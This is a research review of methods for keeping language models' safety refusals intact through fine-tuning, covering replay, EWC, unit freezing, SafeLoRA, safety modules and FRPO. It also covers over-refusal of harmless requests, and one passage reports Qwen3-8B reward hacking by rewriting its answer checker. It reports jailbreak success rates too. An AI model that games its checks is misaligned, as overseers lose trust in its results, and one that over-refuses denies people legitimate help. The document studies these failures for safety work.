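DataRx looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. It gives each answer a refusal score, which measures how much closer the model's internal state is to its average for refusals than to its average for harmful answers. It then subtracts the score of the model's own answer from that of the supplied safe answer. If the supplied refusal scores 0.3 and the model's own answer scores −0.2, the gap is 0.5 and the example is worth including. If the model already refuses and scores 0.28, the gap is only 0.02.

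DataRx selects only refusals, so comparing it with random selection overstates the value of the gap score. For Llama with BeaverTails data, switching from random examples to balanced refusals lowered the ASR by 31 points, and switching from balanced refusals to DataRx lowered it by another 14. The choice of dataset often mattered more than the selection method. For two of the three models, random examples from Aegis worked better than the best selection from BeaverTails.

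Fang and colleagues also found that it was valuable to include difficult requests, meaning those that Llama had answered unsafely. When they kept these requests and supplied refusals, 0.6 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, compared with 5.0 percent when they deleted them. But difficult requests aren't essential. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included only harmful requests that the original model already refused, and supplied answers still cut the ASR to about 1 percent. They used several times as many refusals as DataRx did, so careful selection may matter most when examples are scarce.

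Replay has failed in very small models. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial data. In the safety-trained models, replay raised the ASR by 9.6 points on average and by as much as 45 points. The capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts problems at this size, but the choice of replay examples is a simpler explanation. They were preferred answers from general conversations rather than refusals, and the BeaverTails results show that badly chosen examples can do similar damage in models several times larger. The legal and financial runs with replay also used over four times as many task examples as those without it. Repeating the experiment with well-chosen refusals would show whether model size was the problem.

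### Did the models have room for both?

The best evidence that new tasks and safety behaviors can both fit comes from Llama with output matching. The model learned three new tasks as well as it did without replay, while its ASR and over-refusal stayed within about 3 points of the original model's. Each LoRA adapter had about 13.6 million parameters, or 0.2 percent of the model, and this was enough capacity for both. Without replay, an adapter of the same size lost much of the model's safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not vary the rank or the number of replay examples, so their results don't show at what point capacity would run out.

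Over-refusal is the main reason to doubt this conclusion, because it might mean that a model of this size can't separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones. But when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests in Mistral's replay examples from 30 to 50 percent, over-refusal fell by 11 and 15 points in the two task orders they tried, while the ASR rose by 6 points and 1 point. Changing the examples should not have helped this much if the model were too small to tell the requests apart.

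Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, found a larger improvement in initial safety training. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 2,400 selected examples, half of them harmless requests that looked harmful, and another on the 262,000 examples of a public dataset. Both copies gave unsafe answers about 10 percent of the time, but the first refused 16 percent of harmless requests and the second refused 28 percent. The model therefore had enough capacity to separate harmful from harmless requests better than it did after training on the larger dataset. Even so, none of the training methods in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's table gave Mistral both a low ASR and low over-refusal. Training models of several sizes on the same replay data would show whether capacity limits how well a model can separate the two kinds of request.

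With Fang and colleagues' examples, accuracy dropped by less than 1 point, or rose, in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But Mistral fell from 82.4 to 73.1 percent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and from 56.9 to 52.7 percent on medical questions. Most of the WinoGrande loss came from the particular examples used, not from a lack of capacity. With the same share of examples from Aegis, Mistral scored 80.8 percent on WinoGrande and gave fewer harmful answers, 9.0 percent compared with 12.3.

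A more serious limitation is that the new tasks were narrow and the datasets too small to strain the models' storage capacity much. The experiments also tested mainly the new task, so replay might protect refusals at the expense of something nobody measured. The repair studies partly check for such losses. Zhang, He and colleagues found that MMLU scores changed by less than 0.1 points when they repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4.1. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores rose slightly after repair, although one model lost 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. None of these tests covers obscure facts, which a model short of capacity should lose early.

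Rare refusals might disappear in the same way. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy a limit on average safety loss while getting much worse on some prompts. If the loss rises by 1 bit on 5 prompts out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.05 bits. Replay studies report averages over mostly familiar kinds of harmful requests. To find out whether rare refusals survive, researchers would have to compare the model's answers to each prompt before and after fine-tuning, and include prompts that depend on rare knowledge.

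## Protection by restricting which weights change

Replay requires suitable safety examples every time someone fine-tunes a model. Other methods limit which weights can change, or prepare the model in advance so that later changes do less harm. Some reserve part of the model for safety, deliberately dividing its capacity. As with replay, the score on the new task shows whether the protection makes the model worse at that task.

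### Penalizing changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017 to reduce catastrophic forgetting. The method estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, then adds a penalty to the loss on the new one:

loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i is the weight's importance, taken from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weight alters the model's output probabilities. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.1. A weight with an importance of 100 adds 0.5 to the loss, and one with an importance of 1 adds 0.005, so training mostly moves the second.

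*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses EWC to preserve refusals, treating safety training as the old task. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses the Fisher information to penalize LoRA updates in the directions to which safety is most sensitive. In its tests, ordinary LoRA training cut the refusal rate for unsafe requests from 91.3 to 71.4 percent. Removing the Fisher penalty increased the loss of alignment by 17 percent, so the penalty helped, but much of the benefit came from other parts of the method.

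EWC usually scores each weight separately, which can hide a steep direction that combines many weights. If such a direction changes 100 weights equally, the separate scores understate the harm of a step along it by a factor of 100. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which EWC failed when the old and new tasks had little in common, which seems to be true of refusals and mathematics problems.

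### Freezing the units that safety uses

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, came closest to dividing a model's capacity deliberately. They gave each unit (a neuron or an input channel) one score for safety and one for utility, based on how much its activity varied across the relevant prompts and on the size of its outgoing weights. Units with low scores on both counted as redundant. Others served mainly safety or mainly utility, and the remaining 71 percent or so served both. To check the groups, Li and Kim removed them from Llama-2-7B-Chat one at a time:

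| Units removed | Share of units | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.0 | 58.3 |
| Safety only | 1.3% | 84.0 | 56.9 |
| Utility only | 13.3% | 48.0 | 42.7 |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 19.0 | 55.5 |

They then fine-tuned the model on the Dolly instructions and sorted the units again. More than half of the safety-only units now served both purposes, and the redundant share had fallen from about 15 to 7 percent. Because some units were still redundant, a shortage of units doesn't explain why fine-tuning repurposed the safety units.

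Next, Li and Kim froze the safety-only units and the most important shared ones, about 7.5 percent of the model. In another version, they froze the safety-only units and all the shared ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated as highly harmful:

| Model and data | Before | Nothing frozen | 7.5% frozen | All shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
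| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

The paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting that freezing 7.5 percent lets a model "retain its safety attributes". Freezing prevented about half the damage in Llama 2. It prevented only about a fifth to a quarter in Llama 3, where Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers because they had limited computing power.

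The models with frozen units fitted the new data as closely as the ordinary ones, but needed twice as many passes through it. This was true of Llama 2 even with about 72 percent of its units frozen, so the rest had enough room for the new task. But training loss is a weak test of ability, and both datasets are small.

One detail does fit the capacity-pressure hypothesis. Only 6.6 percent of Llama 3's units were redundant, less than half of Llama 2's share, and Llama 3 lost more safety than Llama 2. But the two models also differ in post-training, and Li and Kim suspect that Llama 3's attempts to infer the intention behind a harmful request create more chances for a mistake.

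### Training only the redundant units

Li and Kim's other proposal was to use redundant units as an "alignment budget". They identified the least important 20 percent of the units in the original LLaMA-7B, froze everything else and trained the model on Alpaca:

| Test | Before | All weights trained | Redundant units trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.2 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.7 |
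| Science questions | 44.6 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| Helpfulness, first reply | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Li and Kim showed that a fifth of the units, chosen because the model barely used them, could learn to follow instructions. They conclude that restricting training to these units avoids the alignment tax, but ordinary training imposed very little tax. It lowered only the mathematics score, by about 6 questions out of 1,319, and it raised MMLU more than the restricted training did. Li and Kim argue that the result should carry over to safety training, but they did not test this, as their data consisted of general instructions, not refusals.

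Later findings are mixed. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one method that transfers safety from a well-covered language to others by editing a sparse set of weights, and another that transplants whole layers. Both support the idea that a small part of a model can carry much of its safety behavior, though neither concerns later fine-tuning. But searches with different datasets find different safety regions, as described earlier, so a frozen set may miss units that matter. Liu and colleagues also found that two standard importance scores often ranked layers differently from a direct test of how much safety the model lost when each layer was disturbed. None of this work repeats the redundant-unit experiment with refusals.

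### Projecting updates

SafeLoRA corrects a model after fine-tuning instead of freezing weights during it. It subtracts the pretrained weights from the aligned ones and treats the difference as the directions that alignment uses. It then projects each layer's LoRA update onto those directions. If the projected update differs too much from the original, SafeLoRA uses the projected update instead.

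In two dimensions, suppose alignment moved the weights along (1, 0) and fine-tuning adds (3, 4). The projection of the fine-tuning update onto the alignment direction is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity to the full update is 0.6. SafeLoRA keeps only (3, 0) if the threshold is 0.7, and leaves the update unchanged if it is 0.5. With the 0.7 threshold, an update of (−3, 4) would become (−3, 0), which points back toward the pretrained model, so projecting onto the alignment direction doesn't guarantee safety.

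Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. For each method they selected the version with the highest accuracy, as a practitioner would. Five of the 16 comparisons show the range:

| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful answers | SafeLoRA harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
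| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 16 cases and increased them in 5. Accuracy fell in 11 cases and rose in 4. The largest safety gain, a drop from 48.7 to 5.8 percent harmful answers, was in the Qwen model that had begun answering everything with a single letter, so much of that gain probably reflects more coherent text and fewer mistakes by the judge.

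Choosing the safest version instead could leave little gain from fine-tuning. On mathematics, it left Llama 8B with 2.5 percent harmful answers and 49.7 percent accuracy, barely above the 45.9 percent it had before fine-tuning. This apparent trade-off doesn't show that the model had run out of capacity, because SafeLoRA discards part of a finished update without further training that could let the model relearn the task in other directions.

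*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead uses projection during safety training, to reduce the loss of capabilities known as the alignment tax. But avoiding direct conflict between updates may not be enough, since Guo and colleagues found serious damage even from the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety.

### Keeping safety in a separate module

A developer can also store safety training in an add-on. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained LoRA modules on 4,000 safe answers to jailbreaks and left the original weights untouched. For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this with training all the weights:

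| Training | Jailbreak ASR | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

An MMLU score of 9.3 percent is far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model had evidently stopped answering many questions, and Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless requests. The small module avoided most of these problems. Results were less clear-cut for Mistral-7B, whose MMLU score fell from 56.8 to 53.4 with LoRA.

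A rank-8 module was enough, and a much higher rank slightly weakened the safety gain, so there was no evidence that these models needed more capacity for refusals. Mou and colleagues attribute the module's success to the fact that its main directions barely overlapped with those of the original weights. But they compared it with only the eight strongest directions in each weight matrix. A large matrix has thousands of directions, which together usually span the whole space, so any module must overlap with some of them.

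They also added safety modules in three rounds, each covering new kinds of jailbreak. Llama's attack success rate fell from 18.3 to 1.5 percent, while MMLU dropped by less than 1 point. These experiments show that safety can be added with little loss of capability, but they don't show that it lasts through later training, because no round trained the model on a new capability. A developer could freeze the module during such training, but the weights around it would still change, and the module might no longer work as intended.

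### Training safety into a flat region

The methods above restrict fine-tuning itself or correct its results. A developer who releases a model's weights can't make customers use them, so Sabbaghi and colleagues change the original safety training instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average score. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), aims to raise the lowest average score among all models whose output probabilities are close to the current one's. This leads to maximizing

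−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the score of an answer, E is the average over the model's answers to a prompt, and a smaller λ gives more weight to low scores. Suppose one model always scores 0.85, while another scores 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. The second has the higher average, 0.90. With λ at 0.2, FRPO's objective is 0.85 for the first and about 0.45 for the second, so it favors the consistent model. If harmful answers already have a probability of 10 percent, later training doesn't have to change much to make them common.

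Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with either FRPO or the standard method, then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or GSM8K. The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates and learned the new task just as well. Mistral reached 56.2 percent on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5 percent without it. For Mistral, the advantage held across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings.

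In a second experiment, which involved no safety behavior, a Qwen model was trained on mathematics and then on 25,000 coding examples. With the standard method, its mathematics score fell from 73.0 to 42.3 percent. With FRPO it fell only to 64.5 percent, and the coding scores were almost the same, at 62.5 and 62.4. Both models had the same number of parameters and learned the coding task equally well, so a lack of capacity can't explain the 22-point difference in their mathematics scores. The experiment also shows that a model can lose a capability as easily as it loses refusals.

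Model size did matter in another of their tests. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters the same kind of standard safety training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. For a given change in output probabilities, larger models forgot less, as the capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts. Because this was true of helpfulness as well as safety, the result supports a general link between size and forgetting, but not the claim that safety is lost first.

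When later training rewarded long, helpful answers, the FRPO settings that preserved more safety slightly reduced helpfulness. FRPO also protects only against changes up to a chosen size. Other attempts to make models resist change can block useful learning too. Llama-3-TAR, a model trained against simulated attacks, gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K partly because its helpfulness score had collapsed to about 0.1.

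Liu and colleagues' short extra training stage, described earlier for quantization, pursues flatness in the weights. It uses zeroth-order optimization, which estimates each update without calculating a gradient:

update direction = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

The method shifts the weights a small distance in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then compares the safety loss at the two points. Ten such steps improved robustness more than ten further steps of ordinary training, but the gains were small. Under strong random noise in the weights, the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B was 16.7 percent originally, 12.0 percent after 100 steps of ordinary safety training, and 10.7 percent after the extra stage using this method.

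Liu and colleagues tested noise and quantization but not fine-tuning. Under Springer and colleagues' curvature account, random weight changes should do much less harm than fine-tuning, so resistance to noise may be weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

### Assigning behavior to chosen weights

Searching for a safety region after training is unreliable, so some researchers decide in advance where a model will store a behavior. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking gradients so that each training example changes only certain weights.

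In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the technique against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They add two sets of neurons to the model. Answers that a monitor flags as cheating can update only one of these, the "forget" set, while other answers update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

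In one test, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answers. The monitor recognized only one of three ways to cheat. Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to cheat in a different way about 26 percent of the time. With gradient routing, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of its answers during training, but almost never after Ward and colleagues deleted the forget set. It also solved puzzles honestly about 16 percentage points more often than before training. When they added and deleted the same neurons without routing the gradients, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

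So training can confine a behavior largely to chosen weights, even when the labels are incomplete. The experiment removes an unwanted behavior, though, and doesn't test whether a wanted one survives later training. A developer could try routing refusals into reserved neurons and then freezing those neurons, but refusals also depend on knowledge stored elsewhere in the model, which later training could still change.

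### Safety training in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary safety training can train the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already respond safely, so the unsafe experts change too little.

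An experiment on OLMoE, a small open model, demonstrated this. After ordinary safety training, at least 99 percent of its answers to three kinds of jailbreak were harmless. Forcing the model to use its original routing lowered the rate to between 54 and 61 percent.

The RASA method identifies experts that are active more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request. It trains only those experts, about 10 to 15 percent of each layer, while the router stays fixed. It then trains the router to treat disguised requests like plain ones. After the original routing was restored, 94 to 96 percent of answers were still harmless. Returning the trained experts to their old weights cut the share of harmless answers from 100 to 31 percent, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts left it at 92 percent.

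General test scores stayed about the same, but over-refusal rose from 5 to 24 percent in a Qwen model trained on all three kinds of jailbreak. The tests measured resistance to jailbreaks but not to later fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues also tested SafeMoE, which is meant to prevent drift by keeping routing close to that of a safe model during fine-tuning. It improved resistance to jailbreaks only slightly, though it wasn't designed for that purpose.

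### Long and repeated fine-tuning

Most direct tests of protection cover one short round of fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained for one or two passes through the new data, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for five. If the curvature account is right, small movements toward the sensitive directions could add up over a longer run, and freezing some units would not stop the others from drifting. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that longer training on a single task often restored some safety even without protection.

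Safety may be harder to preserve when a model is trained on a series of different tasks. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three-task experiment, SafeLoRA gave partial protection at best. SafeAnchor, a method cited in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), is meant to keep safety from eroding as a model adapts to one field after another. A good test of reserved weights would train a protected model on many tasks in a row, alongside a copy with the same number of randomly chosen units frozen, and measure refusals and new skills after each task.
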